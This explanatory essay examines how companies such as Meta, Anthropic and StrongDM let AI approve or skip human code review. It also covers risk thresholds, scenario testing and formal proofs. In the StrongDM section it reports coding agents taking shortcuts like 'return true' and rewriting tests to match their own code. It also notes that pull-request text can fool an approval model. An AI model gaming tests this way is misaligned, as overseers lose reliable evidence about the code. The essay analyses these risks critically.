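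Ona doesn't let engineers classify their own changes, because they would be tempted to choose the low-risk label. Engineers can still adjust a change until an automatic classifier labels it low-risk. In Meta's experiment, the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher in the group with the extra reviewer. Paraspatki and colleagues interpret this as a sign that engineers made their changes safer. Some probably did, but an engineer who learns what lowers the risk score can lower it without removing the danger. The researchers acknowledge that the score is a model's prediction and not a measure of actual harm.

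### Thresholds that loosen over time

A company that lets AI approve the safest quarter of its changes, and has no incidents, will want to try the safest half. Meta did this, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* argues that companies can gradually relax cautious thresholds as they gain confidence. Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its changes, mentions a goal of more than 50%.

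Loosening the threshold can be sensible, but good results below it are weak evidence about the changes above it. Suppose 0.1% of the safest 1,000 changes are harmful and 0.9% of the next 1,000 are. If the company lets AI approve all 2,000, the overall rate is 0.5%, which may still look acceptable. But the company should base its decision on the 0.9%, because only the second 1,000 changes lose their human review. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) reports that about 15% of severe incidents came from the half of changes that an early version of Meta's risk model scored as safer.

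A relative threshold such as "the safest half" can also loosen without anyone deciding to change it. If agents start submitting riskier changes, the safest half gets riskier too.

A developer who has to wait for an unnecessary review will notice that the change was wrongly rated high-risk and may report it. When a change is wrongly rated low-risk, it merges, and nobody has the same reason to notice the mistake. A team that adjusts its classifier mainly in response to complaints will therefore make it more lenient.

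PagerDuty describes a related problem. It wants to grant automatic approval based on how often people approve an agent's changes, but once those changes merge automatically, people no longer review them and so stop producing that evidence. It plans to have people review a sample of the changes, and suggests occasionally returning a whole group to full human review to check whether the agent still does as well.

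Growing review queues add pressure to raise the limit for AI approval. *Agentic Code Quality* (Osmani, 2026) lists lowering the quality bar as one way to respond when agents produce changes faster than a team can check them. Raising the limit is a quick way to lower the bar, since it may take only one edit to a settings file.

Some companies make such edits harder. At Ona, changes to the criteria or the AI reviewer's prompt need approval from the head of product design and engineering, and replacing the model counts as a policy change. Rewind lets engineers suppress a type of warning they find unhelpful, but the suppression expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again.

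A person should review a change if *p* is greater than *c* / (*d* × *L*), which is 0.5% for the shop's refund code with a careful reviewer. That limit should rise if reviews become more expensive or less effective, or if the shop makes faults less costly. A long queue can justify raising it, because it increases the cost of delay. A few months without incidents can justify a lower estimate of *p* for the kinds of change that merged in that time, but not a higher limit for other kinds.

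## Merging without human approval at Meta and Anthropic

In Vercel's trial, 671 changes skipped human review. Meta's system has merged more than 331,000 changes, and the Anthropic team that builds the coding agent Claude Code wants most of its changes to merge without a second person reading them. Meta and Anthropic have both published how they decide which changes need human review, along with some results.

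### How Meta's RADAR decides

Meta named its system RADAR, for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, published in May 2026, the company built it because developers were producing more code than their colleagues could review. Over one year, diffs per developer rose 51%, and the amount of code in each diff that a person landed roughly doubled. Some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

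Suppose an AI agent at Meta deletes some dead code, meaning code that nothing uses any more. The agent follows a runbook, a set of prewritten instructions for one kind of task. Its diff has to pass through five stages to land without a person's approval:

1. **Source.** Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have landed a minimum number of diffs, caused no production incidents, and had few reverts and few rejections by people. Each runbook has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 diffs. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that caused incidents or that work on sensitive code.
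2. **Fixed rules.** The diff must not touch open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, or code for which Meta requires additional reviews.
3. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. The diff normally has to be among the safest 20%, or among the safest 50% if Meta has approved the runbook for the looser limit.
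4. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into a category. Safe categories include deleting dead code, reformatting, and adding tests or log messages. The model must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Any sign of a bug, a security hole, a performance problem or a major restructuring disqualifies the diff.
5. **Delay.** The diff waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then lands.

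If the diff fails a check, a person reviews it instead.

The delay is weaker than ordinary review because a diff that nobody looks at lands automatically instead of waiting for approval. Meta doesn't report how long the delay lasts, how often anyone uses it to stop a diff, or how often the AI reviewer is right when it rates its confidence at 8.

The paper is unclear about which edits the AI reviewer may approve. One passage requires every edit to fall into a safe category, while another allows edits that change what the software does if the AI judges them correct and low-risk. The online shop's delivery fix changes a business rule, so RADAR might well send it to a person, although Monperrus would let agents approve it. Meta doesn't break its results down by kind of change. If most of the diffs that RADAR landed were cleanup, they are weak evidence for letting agents approve small features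 and bug fixes, as Monperrus also wants.

### Agents' changes and people's changes

RADAR treats a diff differently depending on who or what wrote it.

| Author of the diff | Risk limit | AI review of each diff | When a person reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always makes the same edit | None | No | Meta approves the script once |
| Script that uses a language model | Usually the safest 20% | Yes | Only if the diff fails a check |
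| Agent following a runbook | Safest 20% or 50% | Yes | Only if the diff fails a check |
| Person | Safest 5% by default | Yes | After landing, or not at all |

A simple script might replace an old function name with a new one in thousands of places. Once someone has checked the script, reading every replacement would add little, so Meta reviews the script instead of each diff.

Diffs written by people go through two rounds of checks. In the first, the author must have a suitable job and belong to an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who take turns responding to failures. Interns qualify after 60 days. The diff must also avoid listed files and phrases, have acceptable CI results, and pass the AI review and the risk limit. The author can then land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. In the second round, RADAR applies stricter criteria, which Meta doesn't specify,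 and a diff that meets them needs no human review, even after landing. Authors can always choose to wait for a colleague's review before landing a diff.

By default, then, an experienced engineer's diff has to meet a stricter risk limit than an agent's. This makes some sense because a runbook produces many similar diffs, so its record is a reasonable guide to the next one, while an engineer's next diff may be nothing like the last.

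Meta acknowledges that automated and human diffs are getting harder to distinguish, because people also use AI to write the diffs they submit under their own names. The risk limits also vary within the company. One organisation has loosened its limit for automated diffs so much that it effectively relies on the AI review instead.

### What Meta found

RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. On its busiest days it reviewed 25,000. The diffs it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other diffs and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Meta doesn't publish the rates themselves, so we can't tell how many incidents there were.

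These comparisons cover every diff that RADAR reviewed, including those it did not land. Some of those went to people, and some may never have landed and so couldn't have caused an incident. Including them makes the figures look somewhat better than they should, but it can't explain most of the difference. Even if every incident and revert came from the 62% of these diffs that RADAR landed, those diffs would have had about 1/31 the incident rate of other diffs and a little over half the revert rate.

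Meta also reports that RADAR cut the median time from publishing a diff to closing it by "over 330%". This can't be true, because a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. Meta may mean that diffs reviewed by people took 3.3 times as long (a 70% reduction) or that they took 330% longer (a 77% reduction). The company reports a 35% reduction in the time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review. Simple diffs would probably have closed sooner than others even without RADAR.

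Meta concludes that raising RADAR's risk limit from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50% did not make the system less safe. But it reports only one incident rate and one revert rate for all 535,290 diffs, not separate rates for before and after the change.

### How much of the difference is selection

RADAR chooses diffs that look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents than other diffs no matter who reviews them. Meta's own figures suggest this selection effect is large.

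As an example of what the Diff Risk Score can do, Meta says that flagging 10% of diffs can catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Take 10,000 diffs, of which 100 cause an incident. The 1,000 flagged diffs include 60 of the harmful ones, a rate of 6%. The other 9,000 include 40, a rate of 0.44%. The ratio between the two rates is

(0.60 / 0.10) / (0.40 / 0.90) = 13.5

The flagged diffs would therefore cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest, even if the same people reviewed all 10,000 with the same care.

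RADAR divides diffs somewhat differently, since its limit can be as loose as the safest 50%. With the early version of the risk score, about 15% of severe incidents came from the safer half of changes, so the riskier half caused them 5.7 times as often. To get from 5.7 to 50, RADAR's other filters would have to make the remaining diffs about nine times safer. That seems possible to me, because the filters exclude sensitive code and runbooks that have recently caused incidents, and the AI review favours edits that rarely break anything, such as new comments.

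The AI reviewer may also have prevented some incidents by finding real bugs, but the published figures don't measure how many. Dropping human review could even have increased incidents without this being visible in the figures. For example, if the same diffs would have had one-hundredth the incident rate of other diffs had people reviewed them, then dropping human review doubled their rate to the one-fiftieth that Meta reported.

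The much smaller difference in reverts also fits this explanation. Meta designed the score mainly to predict incidents, so choosing diffs by that score should reduce incidents more than reverts. There are other possible reasons, such as engineers sometimes reverting a diff as a precaution.

Meta acknowledges that it did not assign diffs to RADAR at random, which is the main weakness. It adds that the eligibility rules changed during the rollout, that engineers can fix a fault without recording an incident, and that it can be hard to tell which diff caused an incident when several land close together. Its measures also do not capture whether the code remains easy to maintain.

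The most direct evidence about human review is a footnote reporting that experts examined all the incidents linked to diffs that RADAR reviewed, and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means that human review would not have prevented any of them. Hindsight usually makes a fault look more obvious than it was, so experts who still think a reviewer would have missed it deserve some credence.

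However, there may have been very few incidents. If there were five, and a reviewer had a 24% chance of stopping each, as in the earlier example, the reviewer would still have had a 25% chance of stopping none. The footnote also doesn't explain how the experts decided, and Meta has an interest in the answer.

An experiment could show whether skipping human review causes more incidents. If one in 10,000 eligible diffs causes an incident with human review, and two in 10,000 do without it, Meta would need about 235,000 diffs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RADAR could gather that many in three weeks at its busiest rate. But people would have to carefully review 235,000 low-risk diffs, which is the work RADAR was meant to spare them.

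### How the Claude Code team merges changes

Anthropic's case covers a whole product, including its riskier code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the team works now that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code. The pressure to automate review is even greater in Anthropic's main codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's. The number of changes merged there each day grew from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 1,250 people a full working day.

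The Claude Code team does much of its checking before opening a pull request. Claude runs the tests, builds the program and looks for common coding mistakes, and another agent reviews the change in a fresh session. Once the pull request opens, CI tests the code on several platforms. Some agents search for bugs while others vote on whether each suspected bug is real, and a separate AI review covers security. The team blocks the merge until someone deals with any open findings.

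A risk classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. According to paddo, a person must always approve changes to some code, including billing, the program that installs updates and the CI files, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. These exceptions are sensible because a wrong charge reaches customers' bank accounts, someone who can edit the CI files can weaken the other checks, and a broken updater may prevent users from receiving the fix. The developer Simon Willison similarly noted in July that people still reviewed critical changes, while the team increasingly relied on automated review for the product's "outer layers".

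Approved changes enter a merge queue, which repeats the checks with each change applied to the latest version of the codebase. This can catch two changes that work separately but not together. The team puts changes behind feature flags, which can turn a feature off without a new release. Anthropic's employees try the changes first, then the team releases them to users of the "latest" version and later to users of the "stable" one. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag, revert the change or release a fix.

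One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight, so the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to reconsider the approach. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team also found a reviewer spending most of its effort on code that predated the change. The team now turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer, and keeps a new prompt, tool or model only if the reviewer's score improves. This should help catch faults like the earlier ones, but all the reviewers are Claude and may share blind spots.

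The team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents. If that person is the author, no one else has reviewed the code. Wang counts both the time people spend reviewing and the time they spend fixing what bad code breaks.

### Fewer reverts per change, but perhaps more reverts

From June to September 2026, the team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, and the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 3%, it reverted 30. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 1.8%, a 40% lower share, it reverted 36.

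If merges grow by a factor of *m* and the share reverted falls by a fraction *f*, total reverts change by a factor of *m*(1 − *f*). When merges exactly double, the total falls only if the share reverted falls by more than half. "More than 40%" could be more than half, so the published figures don't show whether the total rose or fell. A fall of exactly 40% would mean 20% more reverts, which would be reasonable for twice as many useful changes, provided the failures weren't more serious.

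The lower share is good evidence that quality did not collapse as AI took over more of the reviewing. But Anthropic calls Claude's review "one layer of a broader process" in *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), so we can't credit the improvement to AI review alone. Anthropic also released better models during 2026, which may have written better code.

The share of changes reverted could also have fallen without any drop in faults, because a team has less reason to revert a change when an agent can write a fix in minutes.

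Staged release depends on someone noticing a fault and working out where it came from. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the bug that made Claude Code forgetful in March, even though its own engineers use the product. A crash on startup should be much easier to catch this way than a slight drop in quality.

### How Claude Approvals can let a change through unreviewed

Anthropic now sells a version of this approach. On November 23, it released a public beta of Claude Approvals, which lets Claude approve changes under rules the customer writes. GitHub's AI reviewer could already approve changes.

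*Claude Approvals*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, describes a policy file that the customer adds to the codebase. Each rule in it covers certain files and specifies how many people must approve a change to them and whether Claude may approve it too. Anthropic calls the required people "seats". Billing code could have two seats, for example, and test data one. A rule can depend on facts, such as how many lines changed or who opened the pull request, or on a model's judgement of how risky the change is. When several rules cover the same change, the strictest one applies.

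The flexibility makes it easy to require less review than intended. The documentation warns about several settings:

| Setting | What can merge |
|---|---|
| GitHub doesn't require the Claude Approvals check | A change that the policy would have stopped |
| One seat | A developer's change that nobody else has looked at |
| No seats | An agent's change that no person has looked at |
| Claude may approve, without a condition that Code Review passes | A change that no AI has reviewed |

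The last setting lets Claude approve a change, but it doesn't start a review, because approving and reviewing are separate functions. Claude's approval then means only that the policy allows the change.

Suppose the online shop writes a single rule for its whole codebase that has no seats and lets Claude approve everything. An agent rewrites the refund code and opens a pull request. Claude approves it without a review, and GitHub counts this as the one approval the shop requires, even though no person has inspected the change either. The policy can't take CI results into account, so the change can merge with failing tests unless the shop has separately configured GitHub to require them to pass.

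Even a cautious trial can reduce review. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe mode, in which the product shows what it would decide without enforcing it, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*. But in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* (2026), ryanvale points out that adding a policy file can stop Anthropic's automatic Code Review, even in observe mode. This normally happens when the policy covers every file in a change and no matching rule mentions Code Review. GitHub also usually treats the observing check as passed, so a team could see a green mark on changes that its AI reviewer no longer reads.

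In *Claude Approvals*, Mawer (2026) objects to one of the sample policies that Anthropic offers new customers. Once Claude's review passes, this policy requires one person, who can be the developer who opened the pull request. It therefore removes human review in the strict sense from most changes that pass AI review. Anthropic's own team has a similar goal, but it also has the other protections that Wang describes.

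The product also protects fewer files by default. It always requires human approval when a change affects the approval policy itself or certain other settings. But it doesn't protect the files that instruct a company's agents, or the folder where GitHub projects keep their CI instructions, unless the customer adds that protection. The Claude Code team always has a person approve changes to CI files, so a customer who wants the same safeguard has to set it up.

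Mawer proposes that a model's judgement may add human reviewers but never remove them. Wrongly removing a reviewer is more harmful than wrongly adding one, and Anthropic's documentation warns that authors can cause a wrongful removal by what they write in a pull request.

This rule would forbid much of what Vercel and Meta do, since both use a model to decide that a change doesn't need human review. A looser version would let the model waive human review only for files that a fixed rule already treats as low-risk. An attacker who fooled the model could then get a change to the help pages approved, but not one to the login code.

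Some of Anthropic's advice to customers is less permissive. Its guide to setting up AI review, *ai in the pr review loop*, still has a code owner approve every change, although the guide may predate Claude Approvals. Even in the example Anthropic used to advertise the product, a person approved the documentation fix before it merged.

### What other companies could copy

Meta landed hundreds of thousands of carefully chosen changes without prior human approval and had few incidents. The Claude Code team moved most of the code reading to AI while reverting a smaller share of its changes. Both kept other protections, so a company that copies only their approval rules could get much worse results. Neither case shows how much human review would have added.

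Suppose a company's tests stop 90% of faulty changes. It releases each change to 1% of users first, and notices 80% of the remaining faults at that stage. On average, a fault that passes the tests then reaches

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

of users. Another company's tests stop only 60% of faulty changes, and it releases everything to all users at once. Four times as many faults get past its tests, and each reaches almost five times as many users, so the same code does about 19 times as much harm.

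This can change whether human review is worthwhile. If an average change causes $10 of expected harm at the first company, a reviewer who prevents half of it saves $5, which is less than the $40 the review costs. At the second company, the reviewer saves about $96, so the review is worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but for the same reason, a change that Meta can safely leave to AI may need a human reviewer elsewhere.

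A small company will also find it hard to build the track record that Meta relies on. By the formula that Vercel used, a company needs about 3,800 changes of one kind with no reverts to be reasonably confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such changes need reverting. A Meta runbook that lands 2,000 diffs a day could reach that number in two days. The team with 80 changes a week would need 48 weeks, even if all its changes were of that kind.

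Anthropic has another advantage over most companies: its developers use Claude Code for their own work, so they can notice faults before customers do. A hospital's software developers don't admit patients, and an online shop's staff may rarely place an order, so they would learn less from an internal trial. These companies could instead release changes to a small group of customers, if they can detect problems quickly and a fault wouldn't seriously harm those customers.

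Rollback also has limits because, as paddo (2026) explains in *The Rollback Is the Product*, some changes can't be undone. Reverting a change to the refund code stops further wrong refunds but doesn't recover the money, and reverting a change that leaked an address doesn't make the address private again. For such changes, a company has to prevent the fault or limit what the software can do, for example by capping the total refunds per day. paddo also notes that the worst outages of the past year started with configuration, data or automation rather than a pull request, so those changes need tests and staged release too.

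Some of what Meta and Anthropic do takes little effort to copy. A company can approve a simple script once instead of reading every edit it makes, require human approval for all changes to billing and CI files, and test its AI reviewer on past incidents. A company with weak tests could let AI approve documentation and other changes that rarely break anything, and use the time saved to write tests and practise rollbacks. It should extend AI approval to riskier code only after those protections have caught some real faults.

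## Judging software by its behaviour instead of reading it

Meta and Anthropic still have people read some of their code, but a few teams hold that nobody needs to read the code as long as the software's behaviour is checked thoroughly enough. The best-known example is a three-person team at StrongDM, whose software controls who can use a business's internal systems. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's two main rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it. McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025.

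Dan Shapiro, who has watched dozens of companies adopt AI for programming, would put this approach at the top of his five-level scale. He based the scale, described in *The Five Levels*, on one the US government created for self-driving cars in 2013. His scale runs from "spicy autocomplete" to level 5, the "dark factory", a term for factories where robots work with the lights off. The Claude Code team falls short of level 5 because a person must still approve changes to billing and some other code.

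### How StrongDM's factory works

Suppose the online shop used StrongDM's method to build a returns page. People would write a specification, such as "customers can return an item within 30 days and get back what they paid", and agents would write the code.

Ordinary tests were too weak a check. McCarthy reports that agents took shortcuts such as writing "return true", which makes code give the answer "yes" whatever the input. If the shop's only test is for an item brought back after ten days, code that accepts every return will pass, even though it would also accept a shirt bought last year. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match its code.

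StrongDM therefore uses scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. One might be: "Ana buys two shirts with a voucher, returns one after 12 days, and gets back what she paid for it." The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, so that agents can't change them or write code just to satisfy them. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works very well.

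To run Ana's scenario, the shop needs a payment service. Thousands of trial refunds an hour could exceed the real service's limits, and the shop can't make the real service fail on purpose. StrongDM instead uses simulated copies of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team builds each copy from the service's published interface and known edge cases, then compares it with the real service until the team finds no more differences. A copy can still become outdated when the real service changes.

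Finally, a language model judges whether each run would satisfy the user. The "satisfaction" score is the share of runs that probably would. If the shop runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and the model accepts 985 of the 1,000 runs, the score is 98.5%. A score suits StrongDM better than a pass or fail, because much of its software contains AI agents and doesn't behave the same way every time. But the score doesn't show how serious the failures are. The 15 failed runs could be 15 confusing messages or 15 double refunds, so the shop should set a stricter limit for scenarios that involve money.

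The AI judge can also be wrong. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* warns that it may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. If both treat the full price of the shirt as the correct refund, although Ana paid less because of her voucher, the software could score 100% while the shop loses money. The commentary's claim that no human wrote the test is overstated, since people at StrongDM define the scenarios. A scenario that states the exact refund would catch the refund error.

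The agents keep revising the code until the held-back scenarios pass and stay passing, according to StrongDM's *The Principles*. That makes the scenarios a weaker check, even if the agents never see them. If a faulty version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the agents try 20 faulty versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A team could reduce this problem by keeping a second set of scenarios and running it only once, just before release.

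### Results so far

StrongDM's accounts don't include the number of defects or security holes that reached users, or a comparison of the factory with a team that reads its code. Willison visited in October 2025 and saw working copies of half a dozen services, with simulated users running through scenarios. His visit is evidence that the method can produce working software quickly, but not of how often the software fails. StrongDM's team has also released a program of about 32,000 lines for storing AI conversations, which outsiders can inspect.

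Delinea (2026), another company that sells access controls, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March. Delinea and Yubico, which makes physical security keys, now offer a product that requires a person to authorise an AI factory's high-consequence actions. This doesn't contradict StrongDM's rules, because someone can authorise a release without reading the code. In May, *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), by a member of StrongDM's team, gave milder advice than the original rules. It favoured a system where obvious work goes through automatically and "the scary stuff" waits for a person.

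Other dark factories have had mixed results. *What a User Story Actually Costs in a Dark Code Factory* (Martin, 2026) describes an application of 861,601 lines, built in 779 merged pull requests between March and July 2026. Reading all of it once at 500 lines an hour would take about 43 working weeks. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) describes a factory that Dex Horthy, a co-founder of the developer-tools company HumanLayer, ran for about four months without anyone looking at the code. It failed, and he needed painstaking manual debugging to find out what had gone wrong. These are single cases, so they can't show how often dark factories succeed.

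The method can also be expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. At $100 an hour, the same money would pay for ten hours of human review. The $1,000 covers writing the code as well as checking it, but at that price the method has to produce a great deal of useful software to be worthwhile. Willison finds the approach much less interesting if it adds $20,000 a month per engineer, though he thinks teams with smaller budgets can still learn from it.

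### Trusting an agent like a compiler

People already run a great deal of code that nobody reads. Compilers translate source code into machine code, which hardly any programmers check. A reader of MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), who started programming in low-level machine instructions around 1980, comments that AI is just one more step of this kind. Perhaps programmers can trust an agent's source code without reading it, as they already do with a compiler's machine code.

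A compiler starts from text with an exact meaning. The rules of the programming language define what "total >= 50" does, and the compiler must produce machine code that does the same. This requirement is precise enough for researchers to prove that a compiler meets it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a realistic C compiler that researchers proved correct.

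An agent starts from a request that can be ambiguous, like the shop's delivery rule, which doesn't mention vouchers. Nobody can then prove the agent's code correct, because the request has no exact meaning to check it against.

In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) objects instead that nobody can certify an agent as they could older code generators, because it doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. This difference is real but less important, because an agent that always gave the same answer would still have to guess about the voucher, and if it guessed wrong, it would do so every time.

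A compiler also has many users, so when it has a bug, someone is likely to run into it and report it. An agent's mistake in the shop's refund code exists only at that shop.

Nir Shavit, the MIT professor who wrote the essay, makes an argument for leaving code unread that doesn't depend on compilers. He expects AI to write code that works well but that people can't follow, much as chess programs play moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. People would then study a program by observing its behaviour, as scientists study nature, and would rely on AI tools to establish that it is correct and safe. He may be right about where AI is heading, but a company can still insist on readable code if it thinks the benefits outweigh any loss of speed.

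### What scenarios can't show

Scenarios cover only the situations that someone thought to include. If an order has 20 yes-or-no details, such as whether it uses a voucher and whether it is a gift, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. StrongDM says it can run thousands of scenarios an hour. At 5,000 an hour, trying every combination would take about nine days. With 30 such details, it would take more than 24 years. A person or AI reading the code may see that gift wrapping has no effect on refunds and rule out most of these combinations at once.

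Security is especially hard to test this way. A scenario can show that Ana can see her own order, but testers also need to know that nobody else can, whatever they try. They can add scenarios in which someone attacks the software, but a real attacker may think of a method they left out. Willison says security software is the last thing he would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code.

Code can also pass every scenario while doing something the scenarios don't test. Krack (2026), in *A software factory needs a review gate it can trust*, shows a change of about 2,000 lines that creates a default administrator account and stores its login details in plain text. A scenario in which a customer logs in and searches for a product could pass without revealing this account. Krack works for CodeRabbit, whose AI review tool flagged the problem in the demonstration. The example therefore supports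 having the code read, but not necessarily by a person, and StrongDM's rules forbid only human review.

Scenarios also don't measure how hard the code will be to change. Code with three copies of the delivery rule behaves the same as code with one until somebody changes the rule. According to Krack's summary, Horthy thinks agents write such code because passing tests gives them an immediate reward, while the problems caused by a poor design may not appear for months. Shavit answers that the AI that wrote the code can always come back to modify it. Untidy code will matter less if agents become good enough at this, but Horthy's experience suggests that his agents weren't good enough.

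In July, Osmani concluded that teams should leave code unread only where the checks are easy to run, frequent and hard to fake, and keep people involved where a mistake would do serious harm and only a person can catch it. By September Osmani, who helps build an AI coding tool, expected every industry to stop reading most of its code line by line once it had another good reason to trust the code. How soon that happens depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo any failures the checks miss. Even then, Osmani wants a person to be responsible for the decision to release each change.

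### Proof instead of more tests

A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody thought to try. It is a mathematical argument that a program has some stated property, written so that a computer can check every step. If charge(*t*) is the shop's delivery charge on an order of *t* euros, the shop might want a proof that

charge(*t*) = 0 for every *t* ≥ 50

If the code adds a charge only when *t* < 50, no order of 50 euros or more meets that condition, so the statement is true. The shop's original code waived the charge only when *t* > 50, so any attempt at a proof would fail at exactly 50 euros, exposing the bug even if nobody had thought of testing that amount.

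In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Kleppmann argues that language models suit this work because it doesn't matter if they make things up. A small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the agent has to try again.

Such proofs used to be impractical for most software. They have historically required years of expert effort (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), but nobody has to read them because the checker verifies them.

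The libraries come from a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 of the project's test programs would finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without crashing or misusing memory. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so they don't require trust in the compiler.

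They depend on an accurate mathematical model of the chip and operating system, and they don't show that the libraries give the right answers. An image library could turn every photo into a black square without crashing. The shop's website could show Ana's address to a stranger without misusing any memory.

### Choosing what to prove

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people need. Each statement in the table sounds useful, but a program could satisfy it and still fail to do its job.

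| Proved statement | A bad program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The program never crashes | It stops immediately without doing anything |
| Unpacking a compressed file restores the original | It never makes a file smaller |
| No customer gets the same refund twice | It never pays refunds |
| Orders of 50 euros or more ship free | It ships every order free |

These are the proof equivalent of StrongDM's "return true". Someone can rule them out by adding more statements, such as one that requires a refund for every valid return. But the proof about charge(*t*) holds whether *t* is the total before or after the voucher, so someone who knows what the shop promised still has to check what *t* means.

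The statement being proved is often much shorter than the code, which can make it easier to judge. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from a payment network: every transaction the network accepts must be able to pay its fees when the network carries it out. People can discuss whether that rule is right without reading the program. However, Category Labs proved the rule for a model of the system, so the proof doesn't cover places where the real code differs from the model.

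*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the same distinction about a recent success at Anthropic. The head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's codebases into formal mathematics, which led to 16 pull requests fixing real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes choosing the model, the assumptions and the statement to prove. Some requirements may not fit a particular formal language. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) explains this limitation in TLA+, a language engineers use to check designs.

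A company doesn't always need to write a new specification for every program. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that if people have to understand each codebase, their work grows with the number of tasks. For some kinds of task, such as translation, it argues that they can instead define once how to generate all the specifications. Mechanical Orchard, which sells a service replacing old business systems, similarly argues in *The Software Dark Factory* that the old system already provides the right answers, so engineers can check the new one against it.

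The comparison with compilers works best for jobs like these, because the old program defines exactly what the new one should do. But that definition includes the old program's mistakes, so a perfect translation of the shop's original code would still charge for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros.

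## What people stop understanding

Somebody has to know what the software is supposed to do, whether a team reads its code, tests it or proves it correct. Code review used to spread some of this knowledge. Osmani recalls that teams learned how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's diffs. If people stop reading them, a company could lose that knowledge even if AI catches every bug.

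### Knowing what, knowing why, and being able to repair

A developer who knows what the online shop's software does can say that orders of 50 euros or more ship free. If she also knows why, perhaps because the courier charges less once the shop sends enough large parcels, she can tell when the rule should change. To repair the software, she must be able to find the copy of the rule that is overcharging customers, even at two in the morning while they are complaining.

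Anyone can find out what the software does by running it or asking an agent to read it. But the code may not include the reason for a rule, and sometimes there was never a reason. In *The model won’t question your premise*, Leth (2026) describes building a food-diary app that tries to work out which food is making someone ill. Leth tested it on invented diaries in which one food caused the symptoms, and tuned the app over several rounds until it seemed dependable.

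In every diary, the food made the person ill about half the times they ate it. Most people would notice such a strong reaction without an app. The model, not Leth, had chosen that figure. It hadn't recorded the choice, and the figure carried over unquestioned into later sessions. When Leth tried a milder reaction, the earlier results no longer held. A reviewer could have seen the 50% in the code, but nothing there showed that no person had chosen it.

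### Naur's argument

The classic account of this kind of knowledge is by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that the main product of programming is not code but a "theory" in the programmers' heads. He takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone has a theory of an activity, in this sense, if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur's argument has five steps:

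1. People will need to change any program they use, because the world around it changes.
2. A programmer can usually make a given change in several correct ways. Some fit the program's design, while others are patches that gradually ruin it.
3. To choose well, the programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
4. Nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, just as nobody can write down what makes two faces look alike. Documents therefore can't contain everything the programmer knows.
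5. A program stays in good condition only while people who have its theory control the changes.

Naur says that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thinks a new team can't recover the theory from the code and documents alone, and would usually do better to rewrite the program from scratch.

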